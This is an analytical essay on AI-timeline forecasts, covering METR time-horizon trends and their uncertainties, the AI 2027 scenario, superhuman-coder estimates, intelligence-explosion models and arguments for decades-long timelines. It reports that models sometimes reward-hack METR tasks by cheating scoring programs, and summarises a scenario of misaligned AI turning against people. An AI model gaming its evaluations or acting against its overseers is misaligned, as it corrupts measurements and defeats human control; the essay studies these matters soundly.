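All three models arrived between the dates given by the two faster lines, and long before the dates given by the slowest. The last row deserves less weight because it combines a second-hand figure with a new set of tasks. Even so, by February 2026 a forecast based on the seven-month doubling time would have been nearly a year too late.

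Ajeya Cotra, who had since joined METR, had allowed for faster growth but was still surprised. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours within weeks of that forecast. She thought her forecast already looked much too conservative, though she did not take the exact 12-hour figure literally.

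Whether the faster pace can last depends partly on what caused it. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post written in response to the January update, attributes the recent speed largely to reinforcement learning and forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. The reasoning is the same as for Todd's second driver. If the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year, is right, the slowdown had not clearly appeared by November 2026.

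In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) gives a different reason for caution. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose with length among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes. A model could therefore raise its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

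Models crossed the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so some of the fast growth since 2023 may reflect easier tasks. But growth remained fast afterwards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, both of which were already past the easy stretch, the horizon rose from 1 hour to 5.3 hours in nine months, doubling about every 113 days. Fithian's result is a good argument against relying on the 89-day figure, but it gives little support to the 196-day one.

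If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026, reaching 167 hours would take about two more doublings. That would happen by April 2027 if each doubling takes 110 days, or by October 2027 if each takes 196 days. On this benchmark, the choice of trend now matters less than whether the 40-hour estimate is right.

### How uncertain the measurements are

METR's suite has few tasks long enough to test the newest models well. To estimate a model's horizon well, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it cannot. Only 31 tasks in the January suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. According to Metavert, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated", and in May the group added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

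The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because success or failure on a few long tasks can move the estimate a long way. At the fast 89-day doubling rate, going from 5 to 66 hours would take nearly a year. According to Lee, David Rein of METR stressed that the group is not being modest when it calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

The human times are another weak point. METR uses only successful attempts, but just 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks in the original study succeeded. If quick workers finish a task while slower ones give up, the average makes the task look shorter than it is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people could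 raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Doubling times were much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If every human time were double the true value, every horizon would be doubled too, and the forecast date would move by one doubling time. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and understate the rate of progress.

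Another way to calculate horizons is far more sensitive to the same data. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares Claude Opus 4.5 with METR's human participants and looks for the task length at which they perform equally well. The post warns against taking the absurd result seriously. If people with better incentives could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the answer falls to 35.9 minutes. METR's horizon is less fragile because it uses a fixed success rate, but this sensitivity is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a model has caught up with people on these tasks.

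The 50% threshold has also attracted criticism. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that language models will lead to AGI, argues that reliability is their main weakness and that a graph requiring only 50% success does not measure it. GPT-5's horizon on the original suite was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) recorded in *tdko's Shortform* when the results came out.

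This criticism lengthens the forecast but does not remove the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability had doubled every 204 days, almost the same as the 207 days at 50%. A forecaster who requires 80% can therefore use a similar growth rate from a lower starting point, as the table of dates does. There is no comparable measurement at 99%. METR says that measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability, which many jobs require, but Marcus is right that the data do not yet establish one.

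Reward hacking forces METR to make a further choice, because a model can sometimes pass a task by cheating the scoring program. METR searches the attempts for signs of it, has several people review the suspicious ones, and changes the scores where necessary. Suppose that a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, with three honest successes, four cheats and three failures. Using the curve from earlier, the possible scores would imply very different horizons:

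| Treatment of the four cheats | Success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 30% | 3 hours |
| Leave them out | 50% | 8 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | 21 hours |

The numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem, and none of these choices is entirely satisfactory. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, though it may be able to. Leaving out the attempt assumes that the remaining attempts are representative. The more a model cheats, the less a forecaster can learn about its ability from a single horizon.

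### From benchmark tasks to jobs

A horizon of 167 hours, or one month of work, on METR's tasks would not mean that AI could do any job for a month. METR's participants were new to each task, like freelancers on their first day. In a small test on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it, and the models' results matched the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. At those ratios, a month of contractor work equals 9 to 33 hours of an experienced maintainer's work, which is still valuable but far less than a month.

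Ordinary work also involves other people, goals that change, and results that no program can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that almost nothing can be learned from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the human participants were a small and biased sample. Kwa and colleagues tested the first part of this objection by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the suite. This is decent evidence that progress doesn't stop as soon as tasks become less tidy, but it is weaker evidence about real jobs, since even the messiest tasks in the suite had to be automatically scorable.

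METR later applied its method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends at very different levels, though much of the data was less robust than the original. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A forecaster interested in AGI must therefore estimate when the slower fields will catch up, which cannot be determined from the software trend.

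Even within AI companies, horizons have been much shorter on real research work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of research tasks requiring two to four hours. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between such results and the benchmark trend is growing.

In the November 2026 update, METR tried to measure some of what the earlier suite had left out. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Designing a good test requires deciding what is worth finding out, which is part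 of the "research taste" that separates a Superhuman AI Researcher from an Automated Coder.

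## April 2025: the AI 2027 forecast and the automation of AI research

METR's measurements don't show when slower fields will catch up with software, so anyone forecasting AGI has to guess. That guess matters less under the most influential argument for short timelines, which holds that AI would only have to master AI research. Automated researchers could then work out how to master the other fields, even those that the methods of 2025 could not.

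The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in 2024 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he pointed out that an AI can do machine-learning research on a computer without needing a body. A leading laboratory had a few hundred researchers and engineers, and he expected it could run more than 100,000 times as many automated ones. Algorithms were improving by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. He thought automated research could fit ten years of that progress, or five orders of magnitude, into one year.

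AI research also suits the training methods that produced the reasoning models. As Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains, a program can check code, and AI companies already employ experts who know what good research looks like. In the article's account of how other jobs would follow, the automated researchers would first produce artificial data and practice environments for the next generation of AI, then invent a learning algorithm that needs as few examples as a person does. An AI with that algorithm could learn an unfamiliar job from a little real experience, so nobody would have to build a benchmark and a training programme for every profession.

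The argument depends heavily on that new algorithm, and this is its weakest step. Tom Reed calls it a "natural inference" that general superintelligence would arrive soon after automated research, but disputes it in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues describe how the inference could fail in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). AI might become superhuman at making training cheaper, where tests give quick results, but remain poor at work that depends on scarce data or on judgement. They add that the inference could also hold, because a narrow system trying to raise benchmark scores might happen to find an algorithm that learns efficiently during use. The argument gives good reasons to expect AI research to be automated before most other work, but much less reason to expect the rest within months.

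### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how this might happen. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written a similar forecast in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and much of it had come true. He later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the project. His co-authors included the forecaster Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander, who summarised the story in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

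In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and becomes superintelligent, or far more capable than any person, by early 2028. The AI companies become something like defence contractors for the American government. China steals the leading American model and stays almost level, and the race leads both countries to neglect safety. By about 2029 AI has automated most of the economy. If its goals conflict with those of people, it could move against them as early as 2030. If its makers succeed in controlling it, power passes to a small group of technology executives and government officials.

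The 2027 date was only the mode, the single most likely year, though many readers took it to be the group's best estimate. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, but the group kept 2027, partly because changing the date would have been annoying. The other authors had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, with about four in five possible futures being slower.

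### Two ways of dating a superhuman coder

The date of the explosion depends on when AI can do the coding that AI research requires. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to estimate when that will be in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario. They defined a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The company must be able to run 30 copies for every human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget, with each copy working 30 times as fast as the best engineer. This is considerably harder to reach than the group's later Automated Coder milestone, which only requires matching the output of the human programmers.

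Their first method extrapolates the growth in METR's time horizons. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, METR's original estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The authors disagreed about how long the horizon would have to become. Nikola Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, because he thought models would do worse in a real company than on METR's tidy tasks.

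They also disagreed with a plain extrapolation of the trend. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that horizons would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. A person who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, they reasoned, whereas going from one day to two may require new skills. The total time for *n* doublings is then:

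Months needed = 45 × (1 − 0.9^*n*)

The choice of curve changes the date by years. These are the results from the median values alone, before any allowance for cost, speed or help from AI along the way:

| Growth of the horizon | Target of 1.5 months (10 doublings) | Target of 10 years (16.3 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | August 2027 | April 2028 |

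The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had compared models with people. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores and extended it to the point where AI would match the best human participants, which gave a date in 2026. They then listed the abilities such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, each would take to add. Two of three forecasters hired from the company FutureSearch did the same.

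| Missing ability | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Greater speed and lower cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
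| Sum of the medians, in months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The model shortened these totals to allow for AI speeding up its own development. It gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. When the forecasters also considered wars, recessions and other influences outside the model, their medians were 2030, 2028 and 2033.

FutureSearch expected AI to complete longer tasks sooner than either author expected. Its later date came almost entirely from the other rows, especially work without tests or clear instructions. METR's automatically scored tasks also leave out that kind of work, so a forecaster can fully accept the time-horizon trend and still expect a superhuman coder five years later than Jurkovic did. The final extra year reflected the chance that governments would intervene, a leading company would suffer a setback, or companies would not make coding their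 top priority.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a pseudonymous writer, titotal, published a long critique of both methods, aimed mainly at the accelerating curve. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, however long the target horizon is. The starting point hardly matters either. If the 80% horizon in March 2025 had been 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, Lifland's target would be reached more than two years later with a constant doubling time, but less than four months later on the accelerating curve. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the shape of the curve, and there were very few data with which to choose that shape.

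titotal also objected that the S-shaped curve for RE-Bench needed a maximum score, which the authors had guessed, and that the predicted RE-Bench results did not fit well with the predicted time horizons. A graph that the group had circulated on social media did not show a typical run of its own model.

Lifland and his colleagues accepted much of this criticism. They apologised for the graph, dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth and agreed that they should perhaps leave RE-Bench out of the model. They defended guessing the maximum score, arguing that fitting a curve with a guess was better than not fitting one. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

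They also acknowledged a mistake in the code, which had exaggerated how much AI would speed up progress on the way to a superhuman coder. If AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.1, and a superhuman coder would speed it up by a factor of 8.5, the factor halfway there should have been about 1.9, but the code gave 3.1. The mistake alone had moved the median about nine months earlier.

The critique was right that the model's apparent precision came mostly from judgement, but that doesn't imply that a superhuman coder was far away. Lifland had already made changes in May in response to other feedback, and they moved his two model medians only to 2029 and 2030. Even the constant doubling times in the table give dates from late 2028 to 2031. The December revision replaced the whole model, and the dates then moved later before moving earlier again.

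### When the research loop sustains itself

A superhuman coder would begin the process the scenario describes but would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Better AI finds improvements faster, but each improvement uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones. Which effect is stronger depends on a number that Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden call *r* in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from Forethought, a research non-profit that studies the transition to advanced AI.

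Suppose a company has fully automated its research and has a fixed number of chips. Each time its cumulative research effort doubles, the efficiency of its software doubles *r* times. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so it also doubles the amount of research done each month. The next doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the last, but the company now works 2^*r* times as fast. Therefore:

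Time for the next doubling of effort = time for the last one × 2^(1 − *r*)

Each round is shorter than the one before if *r* is above 1, and longer if *r* is below 1. Here are the first four rounds if the first takes a year and, for simplicity, the pace of research changes only between rounds.

| Round | Length if *r* = 2 | Software efficiency afterwards | Length if *r* = 0.5 | Software efficiency afterwards |
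|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 4× | 12 months | 1.4× |
| 2 | 6 months | 16× | 17 months | 2× |
| 3 | 3 months | 64× | 24 months | 2.8× |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 256× | 34 months | 4× |

With *r* at 2, efficiency rises 256-fold in under two years. With *r* at 0.5, it takes more than seven years to rise fourfold, even though all the work is automated. Just above the threshold, with *r* at 1.2, each round takes only 13% less time than the last, so the company would need many rounds before the acceleration became extreme.

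If the rounds in the left half of the table continued forever, they would all fit within 24 months and efficiency would become infinite. Real software must have a maximum efficiency, and Davidson and Houlden's model includes one. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth also cannot reach infinity unless the time each round takes rapidly approaches zero. If training and testing a new model always takes at least a month, progress could still be faster than exponential, but later rounds could not shrink to days or minutes.

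Past data offer a rough estimate of *r*. When progress and research effort are both growing steadily, *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take research effort, including staff and experiments, to have been growing about threefold a year. They list several published estimates of progress in algorithms, which imply these values:

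| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | pretraining at the largest scale | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | all stages of development | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | all stages of development | 2.1 |

These values fall on both sides of the threshold. They all depend on how fast research effort is growing, which nobody outside the companies knows. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the same progress implies a lower *r*.

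Daniel Eth and Davidson at Forethought also examined the historical record in 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they found that past software advances were not enough to produce acceleration without some further feedback, meaning that a fixed team of people would have made slower and slower progress. Full automation supplies that feedback by letting the team grow as the software improves. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports Davidson's estimate that this could produce a thousand-fold leap in capabilities within a year, while research based on interviews with AI researchers put the increase in the pace of progress at between two and 20 times.

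The simple model also assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as much research. Davidson and Houlden reduce *r* to allow for people duplicating each other's work. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, thinks modellers have badly underestimated this problem for AI. His *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reviews experiments with groups of agents and finds that extra agents solve many problems faster but soon stop helping with harder ones. He accepts that the data are thin, but they still count against treating a million copies of a model as a million independent scientists.

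### Whether computing power holds research back

Ege Erdil, who co-founded the start-up Mechanize, and other critics object that AI research needs experiments as well as researchers. A new training method that looks excellent on paper may fail in practice, and testing it means training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research computation for the final training of its products and most of the rest for experiments. Automating the researchers would not add any chips, so a company with a million automated scientists might have most of them waiting for computing time.

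A common economic formula expresses a moderate version of this objection:

Research effort = researchers^*s* × experimental computation^(1 − *s*)

Here *s* is the importance of researchers relative to experiments, between 0 and 1. If *s* is 0.5 and experimental computation stays fixed, 100 times as many researchers produce only ten times as much research. Because extra researchers contribute less, the condition for acceleration changes from *r* > 1 to *r* × *s* > 1. With *s* at 0.5, *r* would have to exceed 2, which is roughly the highest value in the table above. If researchers and experiments had to come in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, extra researchers would add nothing once every chip was busy.

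The best reply is that better software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computation, the company can run twice as many experiments with such models. Both terms in the formula then grow with efficiency, and the condition returns to *r* > 1.

This works only if fairly cheap experiments reveal what will help the most powerful models, and there is some evidence against that. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

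Capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computation used for training. If both are 10, capability is 100. If automated researchers raise *A* to 1,000 while *T* stays at 10, capability is still 100, because the new algorithms improve capability only in training runs larger than the company can afford. Nobody claims that AI follows this formula exactly, but the closer it comes, the less research can achieve without more chips.

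Kokotajlo and his co-authors had already allowed for such bottlenecks. In their forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic supposed that AI able to match the best people on RE-Bench might make researchers 50% more productive, but that shortages of computing power would reduce this to a 15% gain in the speed of algorithmic progress. That discount is substantial, but it is much harder to say whether it is large enough for fully automated research, since the shortage would get worse as the number of researchers grew.

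The supply of chips is also growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total AI computing capacity has been increasing about 3.3-fold a year. Automated researchers could speed that growth. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the software loop from one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots manufacture more of them. Both would relieve the shortage, but factories take far longer to build than software takes to write, so an intelligence explosion that depended on new factories would be slower than the one in *AI 2027*.

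The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers a more optimistic comparison with mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous open problems in about three years. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Patel thinks AI research will go the same way because it also rewards enormous persistence in trying fairly simple ideas. But checking a proof takes little compute, whereas testing many ideas in AI research requires an expensive training run. The comparison works best for tasks such as making existing code run faster, which may also run out of easy gains first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent doing such work to a robot that picks the low-hanging fruit.

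Measurement could settle the disagreement. In the most direct attempt so far, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu in 2025 used changes in the prices of researchers and experiments to infer how easily companies can replace experiments with researchers, but the results were inconclusive. A company could learn more by randomly giving some teams extra staff and others extra computation, though that would be expensive. Until somebody does this, the objection is a good reason to doubt an explosion lasting a few months, but it can't rule one out.

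### Estimates of the loop in September 2026

By September 2026 AI was helping with so much research that economists could try to estimate the strength of the real loop. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors multiplied three quantities, and progress would accelerate without more staff or chips if the product exceeded 1:

Strength of the loop = *r* × *u* × *c*

They set *r* to 1, based on the estimate of threefold yearly progress. The other two terms use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. *c* measures how many ECI points better algorithms add, and *u* measures how much each additional point raises research effort. Past models suggested a value of 6.5 for *c*, so doubling the algorithms' efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

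The threshold for *u* is therefore 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would add enough capability to double research effort, which would keep efficiency growing at the same pace. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the threshold would be met if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

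Cunningham and colleagues could only guess at the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When 3.7 Sonnet was released in early 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. By spring 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely an overestimate, partly because research requires more than engineering.

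Naam reached a more sceptical conclusion that same month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He calculated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to increasingly automate research, but thinks each improvement will bring a smaller increase in speed than the last. He also doubts that automation is close. In OpenAI's own data for the first seven months of 2026, agents completed 86% of research tasks shorter than 15 minutes without help, and their 80% time horizon on such work was only about 15 minutes.

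The two estimates are further apart than they need to be, because surveys of productivity are so unreliable. With the other values in Cunningham and colleagues' formula unchanged, the result depends on how much the 16-point improvement really sped up research:

| True speed-up of research | Strength of the loop | Increase needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 0.56 | 1.8-fold |
| 2× | 0.28 | 3.6-fold |
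| 1.4× | 0.14 | 7.3-fold |

In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those figures are more accurate for AI companies than the fourfold figure, the formula gives a result much closer to Naam's.

Other uncertainties could put the loop above the threshold. If algorithms are improving tenfold a year, as one published estimate suggests, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per point. The reported fourfold speed-up would then mean the loop was already sustaining itself. The 9% figure is also an average over more than a year. If the speed-up had grown from 2× to 4× during the last four of the 16 points, the most recent gain would be about 19% per point, with the same average. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid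 acceleration.

Naam argues that overall AI progress also didn't visibly accelerate. That is reasonable evidence against a strong loop, but weaker evidence that the threshold at which the loop sustains itself is far away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop like an epidemic, with a reproduction number that must exceed 1 for improvements to keep amplifying one another. In this model, AI development can cross the threshold before anyone sees it speed up, just as an epidemic can begin with very few cases. Progress can also be fast below the threshold if companies keep adding chips and staff. So even the doubled rate of improvement that METR later found at Anthropic, reported in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, doesn't by itself establish that the loop is self-sustaining.

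## April to July 2025: the case that human-level AI is decades away

*AI 2027* dates human-level AI so early because of its prediction that AI will automate AI research. Without that feedback loop, the date depends on how fast ordinary progress is. Three weeks after the scenario appeared, Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI automates all remote work, with a 30% chance that this happens within ten. Erdil gave only about a 10% chance that software alone would speed up algorithmic progress tenfold for even a few months of the next decade, partly because experiments need so much computing power.

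Erdil's milestone should come later than the AI Futures Project's TED-AI, whatever one thinks about the technology, because TED-AI has to be able to automate 95% of remote jobs, while Erdil's calculations describe a world in which AI is doing all of them.

### Extrapolating revenue

Erdil complained that people who expect AGI soon are extrapolating a trend that nobody has measured. There was no benchmark for the automation of remote work, and extrapolating the share of American income that goes to workers would give a date a century or more away. He preferred to extrapolate revenue, especially that of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the AI industry and publishes its accounts every quarter.

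He first estimated how much revenue full automation would bring. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that people can do from home, and he put the worldwide figure at roughly $20 trillion. The date then depends on how quickly growth slows. The table starts from $150 billion a year, close to Nvidia's revenue at the time. The first three rows assume the first doubling takes a year.

| Growth of revenue | Time to reach about $20 trillion a year |
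|---|---|
| Every doubling takes a year | 7 years |
| The growth rate falls by 15% with each doubling | 12 years |
| The growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling | 26 years |
| Revenue rises by $80 billion a year, as it had since early 2023 | about 250 years |

Erdil thought the 30% slowdown most plausible, because industries that grow this fast usually slow down. Internet companies doubled their revenue every year in the 1990s, but since 2000 their revenue has doubled at most twice after inflation. He also wrote that the exact figure didn't matter, since any slowdown would make the forecast multi-decade. This is wrong, because a slowdown half as severe gives a forecast of 12 years, as the second row shows.

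The $20 trillion threshold is just as important. It is based on AI earning as much as the workers did, but competition could push the price of automated work far below their wages. If AI did all this work for an eighth of those wages, revenue would need three fewer doublings, and the estimate would fall from 26 years to about seven.

Erdil did not expect such low prices at first. He noted that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at research tasks that involve browsing and many separate actions. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on harder work, so that the first AI workers would need at least as much computation as the brains they replaced. He put a brain at 10^15 FLOP per second. By that measure, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 were equivalent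 to only four million people. In 20 years, at current price trends, $10 trillion a year would buy about 10^26 FLOP per second, or ten times the computation of all human brains combined. Erdil considered this a natural date for AI's work to become more economically important than people's.

Erdil's comparison with every human brain gives a later date than his argument requires. If one person in ten does remote work, his 20-year figure implies about a hundred times as much computation as those workers' brains perform.

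Revenue had changed Erdil's mind before. In a debate with his colleague Matthew Barnett that Epoch AI published in March 2025, Erdil said that his median forecast for AI able to do any remote job had fallen from 40 years in late 2023 to about 30, because he had underestimated how fast the leading companies' revenue would grow. A month later he was saying about 20 years, though the wording of the milestone had changed slightly. Barnett asked why he did not simply "update all the way" if every revision pointed in the same direction. Erdil answered that he had not revised his forecast often enough to show a bias.

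The slowdown he predicted had not begun by the end of 2025, when the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI companies' revenue was growing about fourfold a year. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but the internet companies also grew quickly for a decade before their growth slowed.

### Counting the missing abilities

Erdil's co-founder at Mechanize, Tamay Besiroglu, gave another reason for long timelines when Patel interviewed the two of them in April 2025. He said that over the previous ten years or so, AI had gained perhaps three major abilities: playing complex games, using language, and reasoning about mathematics and code. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over the same period, so AI had gained about one major ability every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in computation.

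Besiroglu thought that remote work might also require coherence over long periods, the ability to act independently, and a human-like understanding of images and sound. At the past rate, gaining these three abilities would take nine years and nine more orders of magnitude of computation. He estimated that computation could grow by only three or four orders of magnitude, enough for one more ability, before data centres, power stations and chip factories took up a substantial part of the world's output.

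Barnett drew a much shorter forecast from almost the same history. He argued that if AI had been mastering whole fields every few years and only three or four were left, it might be 10 to 15 years from doing everything. His median estimate for when economic growth would exceed 5% a year was also 10 to 15 years away, while Erdil's was about 35. Erdil replied that computation could not keep growing as it had, and Barnett agreed that this was a good point.

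The two forecasts differ mainly over whether new abilities come from computation or from years of research. Patel pointed out that reasoning had seemed very difficult and then took only a small amount of reinforcement learning. Besiroglu answered that so little was enough only because developers already had huge pretrained models and fast chips, and that building a reasoning model in 2015 would have been nearly impossible. He was right about 2015, but the same point also supports shorter forecasts, because whoever works on the next ability can build on everything that now exists.

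It is also unclear what counts as one ability. Mathematics, coding and reasoning could count as one or three, and people group them only after AI has learned them. Erdil thought the list would keep growing, because each success exposes weaknesses that nobody had noticed. He expected AI to gain one more major ability by 2030, though probably not agency, the ability to pursue a goal and adapt when plans go wrong. The possibility of unnoticed weaknesses is a sensible reason to distrust anyone who claims that only two abilities are left, but it doesn't show that there are ten.

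### Moravec's paradox and the argument from evolution

Erdil's more specific reason to expect agency to come late was Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as moving and perceiving, have been hard for machines, and vice versa. For example, machines surpassed people at arithmetic long before one could reliably pick up an unfamiliar cup.

Evolution offers an explanation. Animals have been perceiving, moving and pursuing goals for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has kept improving how their brains do it. Advanced language may be only 100,000 years old. Chess and algebra are far more recent, and talent at them has hardly affected survival. Compared with what a brain could achieve, people are probably very good at the old skills and poor at the new ones. A machine can therefore beat people at chess with a mediocre method, but it needs an excellent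 one to walk through a crowd as well as they do.

Erdil suggested testing how well evolution has optimised a skill by looking at how much people differ at it. Computer chess needed roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computation and software progress to get from the level of an ordinary club player to that of a world champion. Human brains don't differ nearly that much in size or energy use, so the gap suggests that evolution never optimised them for chess. People differ far less at running, using a fork or, in Barnett's example, assembling flat-pack furniture.

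The models of early 2025 seemed to fit this picture. Claude got stuck in a cave for days while playing the video game *Pokémon Red*, although its training data included many guides to the game and it could probably have told a human player how to get out. Erdil also described a puzzle in which one of several numbered files contained a password. Opening a file cost a dollar, and if a file was empty, so were all the files with lower numbers. The password therefore had to be in the highest-numbered file, but reasoning models opened files at random.

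All this supports the claim that people set a high standard at skills that evolved long ago, but it doesn't show that a learning system needs a long time to meet that standard. Evolution improves skills very slowly, because an animal's whole life gives selection little more information than how many descendants it left. A training procedure can adjust billions of parameters after every batch of examples, and it can use recordings of people who already have the skill. So a hundred million years of evolution may correspond to very little training.

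The human genome is also too small to contain detailed instructions for every skill. Erdil estimated that the brain's learning algorithm must be much smaller than 100 megabytes, so animals presumably learn a lot during their lives. If evolution mostly found a good general learning method, researchers who found an equally good one might get many of the old skills at once.

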